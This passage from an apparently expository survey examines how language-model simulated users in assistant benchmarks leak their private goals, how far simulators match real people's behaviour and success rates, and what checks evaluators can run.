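| Gemini 3.5 Flash | $0.056 | 79.6% | 86.4% |
| Qwen3.6 35B | $0.025 | 77.9% | 61.2% |
| Gemma 31B | $0.018 | 73.7% | 84.5% |
| Gemma 26B | $0.015 | 72.0% | 75.9% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | $0.014 | 64.4% | 59.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | $0.006 | 72.0% | 75.2% |

Changing only the simulated user moved GPT-5.5's average success rate by 15.2 percentage points. The simulated user committed at least one violation in 24.4 percent of the conversations in which the assistant succeeded. In telecom, the assistant succeeded and the simulated user committed a violation in 39.7 percent of all conversations.

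#### Leaks and the success rate

Leaks were the most common failure, with 480 cases against 134 departures from the goal. To estimate how each failure affected the assistant, Jain and Sandhu compared success rates in conversations with and without it, separately for each simulator in each domain. They included only simulator-domain pairs with at least five conversations of each kind. Departures from the goal, such as stopping early or accepting a forbidden outcome, lowered the success rate by 0.515 on average, while leaks lowered it by 0.043. Leaks raised the success rate in some pairs and lowered it in others, with a median effect of +0.033.

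An assistant's success rate is a poor way to detect leaks. In telecom, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 94.7 percent of conversations whether Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-4.1-mini simulated the user, although the two simulators had UFS scores of 47.4 and 73.7 percent, respectively.

The effect may be small partly because the assistant was strong. GPT-5.5 would probably have asked most customers for their names and phone numbers anyway, so getting them early saved it a question without changing the outcome. A weaker assistant that fails to ask would benefit more from the leak. Jain and Sandhu tested only one assistant, so they can't tell how much leaks narrow the gap between good and bad assistants.

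They did find that leaks change the assistant's work. Successful conversations with a leak had on average 1.06 fewer tool calls and 0.26 fewer questions from the assistant than those without one, and the direction was the same for all seven simulators. Leaks may be more common in tasks that need fewer steps, which would account for some of the difference. But across the 374 tasks that all seven simulators completed, the average number of assistant turns correlated much more strongly with a simulator's UFS (r = 0.955) than with the assistant's success rate (r = 0.594), though each correlation rests on only seven data points.

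#### Buying fidelity

Jain and Sandhu suggest setting a minimum fidelity q and choosing the cheapest simulator that reaches it:

U*(q) = argmin C(U), subject to UFS(U) ≥ q

Here C(U) is the cost of running simulator U. GPT-4.1-mini is the cheapest choice at a threshold of 75 percent, Gemma 31B at 84 percent and Gemini 3.5 Flash at 86 percent. Nobody following this rule would choose Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3.6 35B or GPT-5.4-mini, because each has a cheaper and more faithful alternative. For a training run with 64 conversations on each of 1,000 tasks, Gemma 31B would cost about $1,100 and Gemini 3.5 Flash about $3,600.

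The extra $2,500 probably buys no improvement. The published scores give the four domains equal weight. By conversation count, as worked out from those scores, Gemini met every criterion in 318 of 374 and Gemma in 315 of 375. In telecom, Gemma scored higher, at 78.1 percent to Gemini's 71.1.

A single fidelity score can also lead to choosing the wrong simulator. When Jain and Sandhu removed the leak criteria, Qwen3.6 35B rose from sixth place to third and Gemma 26B fell from fourth to last. Simulators' leak scores were almost uncorrelated with their scores on everything else (ρ = 0.071). Someone testing whether assistants ask questions should therefore choose a simulator by its leak score and check separately that it pursues the goal.

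#### How far to trust the scores

Claude Opus 4.8 both wrote the criteria and applied them, so a blind spot in the model could affect both steps. Only one of the two authors checked its work, reading ten tasks from start to finish and reviewing 50 further criteria and judgments. This small audit led to two changes in the procedure, which suggests a larger audit might find more problems.

A mechanical check on telecom gives some idea of what the grader misses. In 54 of 658 conversations, the simulated customer never performed an action on the phone that the correct solution required. The grader still passed every criterion in 23 of them. In some of these, the assistant may never have requested the action. Adding this check to the score would have changed the telecom UFS by 0.9 to 7 percentage points without changing the order of the simulators. With only one run per task, a simulator's habits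 also can't be distinguished from chance in a particular conversation.

### Leaks in film recommendation

Researchers had already encountered leaks while testing conversational recommender systems, which suggest films and other products through chat. *Rethinking the Evaluation for Conversational Recommendation* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2023) introduced iEvaLM, a test in which a language model plays a user looking for a film. The model receives the target film's title and must describe the film without naming it. The prompt includes two instructions never to tell the title directly.

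The simulated user seemed to reveal abilities that older tests had missed. On the ReDial collection of film conversations, ChatGPT's Recall@10 rose from 0.174 with fixed conversations to 0.440 in free chat. Recall@10 is the share of cases in which the target was among the system's ten suggestions. When five people replaced the simulated user in a check with 100 examples, the four systems ranked in the same order. But the people also knew the target titles, so the check could not show whether knowing them distorted the test.

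Zhu, Huang and Sang (2024), in *How Reliable is Your Simulator?*, reran iEvaLM and found that film titles leaked in two ways. Sometimes the simulator named the film despite its instructions, and sometimes the title was already in the human-written conversation that the test continued. The table shows Recall@10 before and after they excluded successful conversations with either kind of leak. OpenDialKG is a second collection of conversations, and they used its film domain.

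| System | ReDial, all | ReDial, leaks excluded | OpenDialKG, all | OpenDialKG, leaks excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KBRD | 0.229 | 0.143 | 0.469 | 0.227 |
| BARCOR | 0.190 | 0.187 | 0.412 | 0.301 |
| UniCRS | 0.454 | 0.245 | 0.494 | 0.316 |
| ChatGPT | 0.539 | 0.271 | 0.774 | 0.552 |

ChatGPT's score on ReDial fell by half, while BARCOR's barely changed. KBRD, which had been ahead of BARCOR in both collections, fell behind it in both. These drops probably overstate how much the leaks inflated the scores, because the systems would have found some of the films without them. Even so, the change in order shows that leaks helped some systems much more than others.

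Leaks in the simulator's replies caused most of the distortion in ChatGPT's and UniCRS's scores on ReDial, while leaks in the existing conversations caused most of it on OpenDialKG. Zhu and colleagues also found that a very high share of successful recommendations came in the first round, before the simulator had said anything. A test designer should therefore check whether the opening material contains the answer before attributing a leak to the simulator.

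### Limiting what the simulator can reveal

The prompt for iEvaLM forbids leaks, but its simulator still leaks the target. Zhu and colleagues' own simulator, SimpleUserSim, has access only to the film's attributes, such as its genre and director, until the system recommends the right title. It also uses different prompts for small talk, questions and recommendations. On ReDial, excluding leaks from the simulator's replies lowered the four systems' Recall@50 by 6.8 to 17.9 percent with iEvaLM, and by at most 0.3 percent with SimpleUserSim. A few leaks remained because the model can draw on other information about films. For example, it might list a favorite director's best work and happen to include the target.

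Kim, Seo and colleagues (2025) go further in *Stop Playing the Guessing Game!* and remove the target. They argue that a simulator built around one film lets the system skip finding out what the user likes. Their simulated users discover their preferences gradually during the conversation. This suits recommendation, where many films might please the same person, but a customer who wants to return a particular water bottle needs a target.

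When the simulator has to be given the secret, a program can check its messages before the assistant sees them. In *Uncertainty as a Planning Signal* (2026), the simulator receives a description of the target item, and a filter replaces any mention of the item's name with a generic placeholder. This takes little compute and works for names and order numbers. But it wouldn't stop a simulator from describing a film so precisely that only one title fits, or from saying "that night we got stranded after the trade fair", which hints at the secret without using the words "Leeds" and "train".

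*ClinVerse* (2026), a simulated hospital for testing medical assistants, uses a two-layer design to keep privileged clinical evidence away from the part of the simulated patient that talks to the doctor. A self-check then filters out replies that might reveal too much.

| Simulated patient | Arbitrary disclosure | Test-related disclosure | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, no self-check | 47.2% | 87.0% | 10.0% |
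| Two layers, no self-check | 36.8% | 66.0% | 19.7% |
| One layer with self-check | 25.5% | 67.0% | 62.8% |
| Two layers with self-check | 5.7% | 13.5% | 84.7% |

Each measure helps on its own, but they work far better together. The refusals are to questions the patient should not answer, so a high rate is good. The table doesn't show whether the stricter patient also refuses legitimate questions, which is a clear risk of filtering.

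Leakage remains a problem despite these methods. *Prompt Optimization for User Simulation in Conversational Recommender Systems* (2026) lists it as one of three critical challenges for prompted simulators, which repeat items from the user's history word for word.

### Checks to run with every test

Evaluators should first keep an item-by-item leak log like the one for the farewell email. A program can search for names, numbers and titles that appear before the assistant has asked for them. Detecting paraphrases requires a person or a language model that has read the private goal and the disclosure rule. Such a judge can only check the simulator against the labels it receives. In Liu and colleagues' audit, the judge was given the intended depth of each item, so it could not independently check whether those depths were correct. Claude Opus 4.8 missed failures in telecom, so people should also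 read a sample of the conversations that the judge passes.

#### An assistant that never asks

The never-asks baseline is the score of an assistant instructed not to ask questions. This assistant should get the same tasks, simulator and number of turns as the others, because it can still learn from the user's complaints. If it scores nearly as well as they do, the test is a poor measure of their ability to find things out. The goal may be leaking, or the requirements may be easy to guess. Repeating the baseline with a fixed opening message written by hand helps to separate these causes, because that message contains only what the designer put there.

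*LexPilot* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes a comparison of this kind. In it, assistants advise simulated clients on Chinese civil cases and predict the court's decision on each claim. The table shows how well three of the ten models agreed with the court, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

| Assistant | Incomplete account, no questions | After questioning the client | Complete account |
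|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.431 | 0.518 | 0.646 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.428 | 0.479 | 0.623 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 0.381 | 0.369 | 0.518 |

Asking questions closed about 40 percent of the gap between the scores with the incomplete and the complete account for Claude Opus 5, and about 26 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. MiniMax-M3 gained nothing from its questions. A reader who saw only the scores after questioning would think all three models had gained something from the client. The large gap between the scores with the incomplete and the complete account shows that the missing facts matter. A designer should confirm this before drawing any conclusion about leaks.

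#### A separate disclosure audit

Zhang and colleagues also tested their simulated client without running an assistant. For each of 72 cases, two legal experts wrote a direct question about a hidden fact, an indirect one in everyday language, and a broad one that mentioned the legal topic without asking for the fact. They agreed beforehand on what each reply could reveal. Finally, they removed the fact from the simulator's information and repeated the direct question to see whether the simulator would reply that it didn't have the information.

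| Question | Appropriate answer | Revealed too much |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 94.4% | 2.8% |
| Indirect | 91.7% | 4.2% |
| Broad | Not scored | 5.6% |
| Direct, with the fact removed | 93.1% | 2.8% |

This design catches withholding as well as leaking, and it needs only four replies per case. However, each reply adds just one message to a saved conversation, so the audit can't detect a simulator that starts well and gives everything away on the sixth turn. For that reason, it can only supplement the leak log.

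The audit's result should stay separate from the assistant's score, because subtracting points for leaks would penalize the assistant for the simulator's mistake. Discarding leaky conversations could make the remaining sample harder or easier than the original, since leaks are more common in some tasks than others. It is better to rerun the affected tasks and report the leak rate and the never-asks baseline beside the final score.

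Comparing rankings can't replace these checks, because a leak that helped all systems equally would raise their scores without changing their order. When Liu and colleagues prompted GPT-5.1 to play the user, every companion system's score went up and the ranking hardly changed, though they don't attribute this to leaks.

### Real users volunteer information too

A customer who calls about a broken phone may give their name before anyone asks, so it can seem wrong to penalize a simulated user for doing the same. A simulated user who reveals nothing without a precise question would be unrealistic. Zhang and colleagues have some evidence on how much people volunteer. They showed 16 undergraduates the facts of real court cases for two minutes, then hid the facts and had the students write to a legal assistant as if they were the plaintiff. Students without legal training included 68.1 percent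 of the key details unprompted, and law students included 86.6 percent.

These percentages show that a simulated user who volunteers nothing would be unrealistic, and that the right amount depends on who the user is. They are not a target for simulators in general, because the students were describing other people's disputes from memory and had been told to give details. Zhou and colleagues found that simulators give more information at the start of a conversation than people do, so the usual error is volunteering too much.

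Jain and Sandhu state that their score measures role fidelity, not behavioral realism. If real customers usually open with their name and number, the designer should put both in the opening message. These details are then no longer private, so mentioning them is not a leak. If only some people volunteer a detail, the designer can include it in the opening message in a matching share of runs. The designer can reasonably aim for few departures from a disclosure rule that already allows for what people volunteer.

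A realistic rule about what the simulated user can reveal may still make a poor test of whether the assistant asks questions. If most office workers would state the word limit, the ban on mentioning the layoffs, and the Leeds train in their first message, a rule that allowed this would reduce the leak rate in the email example from 60 percent to zero. But the careless assistant would still meet all five requirements without asking anything. The designer would then need a task in which people leave out something that matters.

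## Checking that simulated users behave like real people

Researchers can only learn what people leave out of a request by giving the task to people. In a test like τ-bench, a person can replace the simulated user and pursue the same written goal, with everything else unchanged. Researchers can then compare people with the simulator on their messages (how long and polite they are, how early the facts come out, what happens after a mistake) and on how often the assistant succeeds. A simulator can match people on one and not the other. For example, a simulated office worker might phrase every message about Ruth's email differently from a real one and still get the same email.

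The design also needs to compare two groups of people given the same tasks. The groups will differ somewhat, and it would be unfair to expect a simulator to match people more closely than people match each other.

### Replacing the customer in τ-bench

Zhou and colleagues recruited their 451 participants in the United States through Prolific, a website for hiring study participants. Three separate groups each covered all 165 tasks, which produced 495 conversations. GPT-5.2 was the assistant in all of them. Thirty-one language models then played the same customers with the same assistant.

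The comparison of messages has four dimensions.

| Dimension | Examples of what a program counts |
|---|---|
| Communication style | Words per message, very short messages, polite words, dashes |
| Information pattern | Length of the opening message, share of all words in the first two messages, order numbers and other identifiers |
| Clarification | Expressions of doubt or certainty, questions, objections such as "are you sure?" |
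| Error reaction | Signs of frustration, accusations, changes of plan |

Each measure gets a Sørensen–Dice score, which compares the simulator's value M with the human value H:

Dice = 100 × 2·min(M, H) / (M + H)

The score is 100 if the two values are equal and 0 if only one side shows the behavior. GPT-4o used polite words in 49.0 percent of its messages, while people did so in 15.3 percent. Its score for politeness is therefore 100 × (2 × 15.3) / (49.0 + 15.3), or 47.6. The table shows GPT-4o's scores for three more behaviors, calculated with the same formula.

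| Share of the user's messages | People | GPT-4o | Dice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% | 6.7 |
| Polite words | 15.3% | 49.0% | 47.6 |
| Change of plan | 8.4% | 19.1% | 61.1 |
| Expression of doubt | 7.3% | 14.6% | 66.7 |

The formula depends only on the ratio of the two values. A simulator that does something twice as often as people scores 66.7 whether the rates are 2 and 1 percent or 80 and 40 percent, so a rare habit can lower the average as much as a common one. The score also doesn't show whether the simulator's value is higher or lower than people's.

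In one retail task, the assistant asks for a name and ZIP code, and a participant types "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answers in full sentences and adds that it unfortunately doesn't remember the order number. GPT-4o finishes in three turns, while the participant takes eight, partly because his first attempt to identify himself fails. In an airline task, the assistant brings up the wrong booking. The participant repeats "Wrong reservation", while GPT-4o apologizes and asks the assistant for help finding the right one.

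#### The User-Sim Index

Zhou and colleagues combine their results in a User-Sim Index from 0 to 100, the unweighted average of six scores: the four dimension scores, a score for agreement with people's ratings of the conversations, and a score for how well the simulator reproduces the assistant's success rates with real users. The last score is 100 × (1 − calibration error). The calibration error is the average gap between the assistant's success rates with simulated and real users across bands of task difficulty.

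The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. People scored 92.7 when compared with one another. The index includes the rating score, but the table doesn't show it.

| User | Style | Information | Clarification | Error reaction | Calibration error | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 0.081 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 0.119 | 76.0 |
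| GPT-5.1 | 47.3 | 77.4 | 73.3 | 88.1 | 0.172 | 73.5 |
| GPT-4o | 31.5 | 84.4 | 74.6 | 72.4 | 0.096 | 71.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.4 | 71.2 | 50.8 | 48.9 | 0.081 | 60.3 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet was among the least humanlike of the 31 simulators, but its calibration error was as low as that between groups of people. GPT-5.1 behaved much more like people but had twice the calibration error. Someone who wants to predict how often an assistant will succeed should therefore look at the calibration error, not the index. Zhou and colleagues recommend reporting the components separately.

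#### Success rates and the "easy mode"

The assistant succeeded in 63.6 percent of conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, succeeding in up to 77.8 percent of conversations. Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulated users put the assistant in an "easy mode" because they supply the facts early, cooperate when it makes mistakes and rarely get angry.

This explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it. Replacing a person with a simulator changes every habit at once, so the results don't show whether giving facts early or being polite raised the success rate. The measures of how users react to errors are also rough, because they count phrases anywhere in the conversation, not only after the assistant makes an error. Zhou and colleagues warn against reading them as responses to particular failures.

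#### Asking the simulator to act more human

Zhou and colleagues tried to remedy this by describing the missing behavior in the prompt, using GPT-5-mini on 50 tasks. They told the simulator to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, ask questions, push back, and show frustration after errors.

| Measure | People | Standard prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages with polite words | 11.0% | 44.0% | 28.0% |
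| Words in the first two messages | 32.0% | 43.0% | 38.0% |
| Messages expressing doubt | 6.0% | 7.0% | 13.0% |
| Messages showing emotion | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Messages changing the plan | 12.0% | 8.0% | 6.0% |
| Calibration error | – | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| User-Sim Index | – | 70.9 | 64.6 |

The prompt made the simulator less polite, and the simulator revealed slightly less information at the start. But it now expressed too much doubt, after expressing about the right amount before, and it showed less emotion despite being told to show more. The success rates also moved further from the human rates. Zhou and colleagues tested only one prompt on a small set of tasks, and they don't claim that prompting can never work. A designer who adds such instructions should measure the behaviors they don't cover as well as the ones they do.

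### *Lost in Simulation*

*Lost in Simulation* covers fewer tasks and a wider range of people. Its researchers recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, with about 40 people in most comparison groups. Each person attempted four of 18 τ-bench retail tasks. The researchers removed names and personality instructions from the tasks so that neither people nor simulators had to play a character. GPT-4o served as both the assistant and the simulated user.

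To select the tasks, they ran the benchmark five times with GPT-4o in both roles. Every task then fell into one of six difficulty levels, from no successes in five runs to five out of five, and they took three tasks from each level. Their calibration error is

calibration error = Σ wᵢ · |sᵢ(people) − sᵢ(simulator)|

where sᵢ is the assistant's success rate at level i and wᵢ is the share of the human conversations at that level.

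For participants in the United States, the error was 15.1 percentage points, and most of it came from two of the six difficulty levels. On the hardest tasks, the assistant never succeeded with the simulated user but succeeded 30.8 percent of the time with people. On moderately hard tasks, it succeeded 60 percent of the time with the simulated user and 39.0 percent with people. If all six levels have equal weight, these two gaps account for (30.8 + 21.0) / 6 = 8.6 of the 15.1 points.

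The two gaps have opposite signs, so they mostly cancel out in the overall average. The assistant succeeded 45.2 percent of the time with US participants and 50.0 percent with the simulator, a difference of 4.8 percentage points.

#### Luck in the difficulty levels

Some of the error on the hardest tasks could be luck, because the researchers used the same runs to sort the tasks and to calculate the simulator's success rates. If the assistant solves a task one time in five, it has about a one-in-three chance of failing five times in a row (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), which would put the task in the hardest level. Another five runs with the same simulator would probably include at least one success. Even a perfect simulator would therefore have seemed to underestimate success on the hardest tasks.

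Luck is a weaker explanation for the drop on the moderately hard tasks. With GPT-4o as the user, the assistant averaged 67.8 percent over all 115 retail tasks, so rerunning tasks at the 60 percent level would be more likely to raise their success rate than lower it to 39 percent. But this result comes from only three tasks. Zhou and colleagues define a task's difficulty as its average success rate across all their simulators, so chance results with one simulator hardly affect it.

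#### Dialect, age and country

The researchers used the US participants' own descriptions to divide them into White speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The table shows the assistant's success rate with each group.

| Dialect | Ages 18–34 | Ages 35–54 | Ages 55+ | All ages | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American English | 49.2% | 52.2% | 52.1% | 50.6% | 11.7 |
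| African American Vernacular English | 41.0% | 39.9% | 33.4% | 39.4% | 20.3 |

The simulator's average of 50.0 percent is almost exactly right for the first group and more than ten points too high for the second. The gap between the groups widens from about 8 points among the youngest participants to about 19 among the oldest, although only 22 of the oldest participants spoke African American Vernacular English. The overall gap remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Since dialect and race coincide completely in this sample, the study can't show that the wording of the messages caused the difference.

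Participants in the other three countries were all under 35. The assistant's success rate was 46.2 percent in India, 43.7 percent in Nigeria and 43.5 percent in Kenya, and the differences between countries were not statistically significant. The simulator's calibration error was between 15.6 and 18.9 points for these groups, compared with 13.0 for young speakers of Standard American English.

### Why "too easy" is the wrong summary

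Zhou and colleagues' success rates suggest that simulated users overstate how well the assistant performs, but the four simulators trained to imitate users gave lower success rates than people did. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the simulators' trouble following the task instructions. In *Lost in Simulation*, the direction of the error depends on how hard the task is, and its size depends on who the real users are. A developer therefore can't correct a simulated score by subtracting a fixed number of points.

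Both studies found simulated users roughly twice as polite as people, or more, but their findings on message length differ. Zhou and colleagues found simulated users too wordy, while in *Lost in Simulation* simulated users' messages were about as long as human ones (13.4 words on average, compared with 12.6 and 12.4 for the two US groups). The studies used different assistants, tasks and instructions, any of which might explain the difference.

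Conversations with simulated users also fail for different reasons than conversations with people. *Lost in Simulation* examines 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with people, matched for difficulty, and judges who was responsible for each failure.

| Responsible for the failure | Simulated users | People |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 48.9% | 24.5% |
| User | 40.0% | 62.2% |
| Both | 2.2% | 11.1% |
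| Something else | 8.9% | 2.2% |

People playing customers misunderstood their written instructions or followed only part of them, so some of the apparent difficulty of serving real people comes from the difficulty of playing the role. Real customers misread things too, and a good assistant would catch some of these mistakes, so discarding these conversations would make the test easier than real service. Analyzing them separately would still help a developer decide what to fix, because better tool calls won't help a customer who asked for the wrong item.

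The assistant omitted or misstated information it was supposed to give in 31.4 percent of tasks with simulated users, compared with 12.2 to 23.6 percent of tasks with the various groups of people.

Correcting one of the simulator's habits can also reduce the error for one group and increase it for another. When the researchers told the simulator to be polite at most once or twice per conversation, the calibration error fell by 4.9 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English and rose by 2.4 points for speakers of Standard American English. Eleven of the 18 tasks moved to a different difficulty level. Giving the simulator an Indian name and home city reduced the error for Indian participants by 7.9 points, but the equivalent change for Kenya increased the error by 8.6 points. Zhou and colleagues advise developers to have people complete a small set of tasks that includes both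 easy and hard ones, because moderate tasks alone would not reveal errors of this kind.

### Simulated patients

A customer service assistant can handle most of the task itself once it has the facts, but someone who asks for medical advice also has to understand the answer and decide what to do. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom written scenarios about common conditions. The participants had to choose a level of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions behind that choice. Some consulted GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, usually a search engine or a health website.

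The researchers then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o in place of the people. They prompted it to act as a patient without medical knowledge and not to invent symptoms. It held ten conversations for each combination of scenario and assistant, 300 in all.

| Who answered the two questions | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant alone, shown the whole scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
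| Simulated patient with an assistant | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| Person with an assistant | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

When a simulated patient relayed the case, the assistants were somewhat less accurate at naming conditions but no less accurate at choosing the level of care. With real people, both figures were much lower. Compared with the control group, people who consulted an assistant were no more likely to choose the right level of care and less likely to name a relevant condition.

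Much of the loss occurred after the assistant had given a useful answer. The assistants mentioned a relevant condition in 66 to 73 percent of their conversations with people, but people named one in their final answers only about half as often. A rater that only checked the assistant's replies would pass many conversations that left the user with the wrong idea. People also left out facts the assistant needed. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the first message gave only part of the necessary information, and the person added more symptoms later in only seven of these.

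A simulator that scored too high would still be useful if its scores were lower on the scenarios that people found harder. Bean and colleagues checked this with regressions across the ten scenarios. A slope of 1 would mean that if simulated patients scored ten points higher on one scenario than on another, people also tended to score ten points higher on it. For the level of care, the slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33, depending on the assistant. For naming conditions, they were between −0.17 and −0.01, so the simulated scores did not indicate which scenarios people would struggle with. Because there were only ten scenarios, each slope has a wide margin of error.

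Simulated patients also varied far less than people. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and assistant, they chose the right level of care either in all ten conversations or in none. Running one model ten times with one prompt is more like asking one patient ten times than asking ten patients. More runs would make the result look more precise without making the simulated patients more varied.

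Bean and colleagues tested one simulator with a short prompt, and they added this test after registering their plan for the human experiment. The assistants date from 2024. The researchers expect newer ones to know more medicine but are unsure whether people would get better results from them. The findings therefore count against using this simulator to predict human results, though a better simulator might still predict them.

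### A deliberately bad assistant

A simulator used to compare assistants must also react to a bad assistant as people do. *ConvApparel* (Meshi, Balog and colleagues, 2026) tested this with clothes shopping. The researchers collected 4,146 conversations from 897 paid participants and gave about a fifth of the shopping tasks to an assistant they had deliberately made bad. It misread keywords, focused on trivial details and searched the catalog using incomplete product information.

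After each conversation, the participants reread it and recorded how they had felt at every turn. Frustration averaged 0.16 with the bad assistant and 0.06 with the good one, while satisfaction averaged 0.23 with the bad assistant and 0.38 with the good one. A realistic simulator should show a similar difference, even if it has never encountered a bad assistant before.

Meshi and colleagues call this test counterfactual validation. They compared three simulators built on Google's Gemini models. The first had only written instructions, the second also received three similar human conversations as examples before each message, and the third was trained on human conversations. For this test, the human conversations all came from shoppers who had used the good assistant. When the second and third simulators talked to the bad assistant, they showed more frustration, asked more clarifying questions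 and accepted fewer recommendations, as people had.

The simulator that was given only instructions largely failed to adapt. *ConvApparel* (Meshi and Goldman, 2026), a shorter account of the same work, describes it as unnaturally polite and patient. It had been told in its prompt that its mood would probably worsen if it made no progress, and that it could leave if it became annoyed. As with Zhou and colleagues' revised prompt, an instruction about frustration didn't produce realistic frustration.

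A simulated user that is too patient can distort the comparison between assistants. In the farewell-email task, it might correct the careless assistant's draft five or six times, until the draft met the requirements. Many office workers would have written the email themselves by then. Ending the conversation after two failed drafts prevents this, but the designer guessed that limit, and it should be based on observing real people.

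Simulators have no feelings to report, so Meshi and colleagues had a language model estimate frustration from the conversations. On human conversations, this model correctly identified which of the two assistants was more frustrating but exaggerated the difference between them. The size of the difference in the simulators' frustration is therefore less certain than its direction. The test also covers just one kind of bad assistant, and people might react differently to one that was long-winded or repetitive.

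#### When a classifier can tell the difference

The same researchers trained a classifier to distinguish human conversations from simulated ones, and it was right 99 percent of the time. It gave all three simulators an average human-likeness score of 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1, even though two of them had reacted fairly realistically to the bad assistant. A simpler program that used only words and pairs of words was right 92 percent of the time.

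A classifier can therefore identify a simulator by its vocabulary, which may not affect whether the assistant succeeds. Passing such a test would be strong evidence of realism, but a failure gives a designer little idea of what to repair. In the farewell-email task, whether the simulator waits to be asked about Leeds matters far more than whether it uses dashes.

### Are paid participants real users?

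All these studies used paid participants, most of whom were acting out a written goal. Someone playing Ruth's colleague for a few dollars won't have to face Ruth on Friday, so they may give up sooner than the real colleague would, accept a worse email, or forget a requirement.

This concern predates language models. *Comparing Spoken Dialog Corpora Collected with Recruited Subjects versus Real Users* (Ai, Raux and colleagues, 2007) compared recruited participants with members of the public who called the same telephone bus information service. *Report from the NSF Future Directions Workshop, Toward User-Oriented Agents* (2020) cites that work in warning that conversations with paid users don't reflect conversations with real users. *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (2018) also describes results from people with their own tasks as more reliable than results from recruited subjects with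 artificial tasks.

The objection is strongest against the human success rates as absolute figures. Zhou and colleagues measured a 63.6 percent success rate with people playing customers, and nobody knows what the rate would be with customers who had really bought an air purifier. Their quality control adds some uncertainty, because they used a language model to remove conversations in which participants had played the role badly or answered the survey carelessly. In a trial on 51 conversations, the model rejected 15, including six that one of the researchers had accepted. Some of the discarded participants may have behaved much like real customers who are impatient.

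The objection that the tasks are artificial has less force against the finding that simulators and people differ. In the τ-bench and medical studies, simulators and people worked from the same written goal or scenario, so the artificial task can't by itself explain why they behaved differently. ConvApparel avoids part of the problem by asking participants to shop as if for themselves. They could follow their own taste, although they weren't spending their own money. But nobody wrote their goals down, so a state check has nothing to compare the result with.

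Records of ordinary use show how people behave when they aren't role-playing. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) compares 24 simulators with real users on coding and writing tasks and finds a large gap. The simulators miss some common behaviors and add others that real users don't show. In *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol, the best general-purpose model guided only by a prompt, passed a test of naturalness in 10.2 percent of conversations. The best simulator trained for the purpose passed in 71.8 percent, and real conversations always passed. The gap is therefore not due only to role-play or older models.

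Such records rarely show what the user privately wanted or whether they got it. Role-play studies have the opposite weakness, because researchers know the goal but not how someone who really had it would behave. Together, the two kinds of evidence give good reason to reject the assumption that a prompted simulator can stand in for people. They can't establish how far a particular simulated score is from the score that an assistant's actual customers would produce, and the gap found for retail returns may not hold for coding or medicine.

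The 2020 workshop report suggests a partial remedy: study real users first, then base the paid participants' instructions on how those users behave. If real customers often change their minds halfway through, the instructions should tell some participants to do the same. A designer can put the same change of mind into the simulated user's private goal and check whether the simulator and the participants handle it alike.

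## Choosing the model that plays the user

After writing the private goal, a designer has four main options for the language model that will pursue it. In the τ-bench study by Zhou and colleagues, the best general model scored 76.0 on the User-Sim Index, while a simulator built to imitate people scored 46.9.

| Option | What it needs besides the goal |
|---|---|
| A general model with a prompt | An instruction to act as a user |
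| A general model with a real person's profile | A recorded conversation to take the profile from |
| A model fine-tuned on human messages | A large collection of real conversations |
| A model trained by reinforcement to pass as human | Real conversations and a second model to judge the imitation |

Most tests use a general model with a prompt, because this requires no human data.

### Why assistants make odd users

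Companies train general models to give complete, orderly and helpful answers, but users leave things out, turn down suggestions and often stop replying once they have what they want. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, therefore trained a model for the user's side of the conversation. They took about 344,000 English conversations between people and ChatGPT from WildChat, a public collection, and had GPT-4o summarize in general terms what each person wanted. Their model, UserLM, learned to predict each of the person's messages from this summary and the conversation so far. It also learned to produce a marker that ends the conversation after the assistant's last reply, so a conversation with K user messages gave K + 1 training examples. Starting from a Llama model with no training as an assistant worked better than starting from the assistant version.

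UserLM was compared with prompted models on six tests. All scores range from 0 to 100, and lower is better only for overlap.

| Test | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | UserLM-8B | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of words in opening messages | 66.1 | 74.4 | 94.6 | 94.0 |
| Overlap with the wording of the goal | 9.7 | 7.7 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| Ending where the real person ended | 15.3 | 1.4 | 63.5 | – |
| A detector's confidence that a person wrote the message | 0.0 | 3.3 | 80.2 | 90.2 |
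| Staying in the user's role | 80.2 | 38.9 | 94.0 | – |
| Refusing to be diverted from the goal | 88.7 | 71.0 | 94.7 | – |

The score for endings is F1, which is high only if the simulator finds most of the real endings and adds few false ones. In the role test, the user asks a multiple-choice question, and the assistant replies that it doesn't know and asks the user for the answer. GPT-4o, playing the user, offered an answer about 61 percent of the time.

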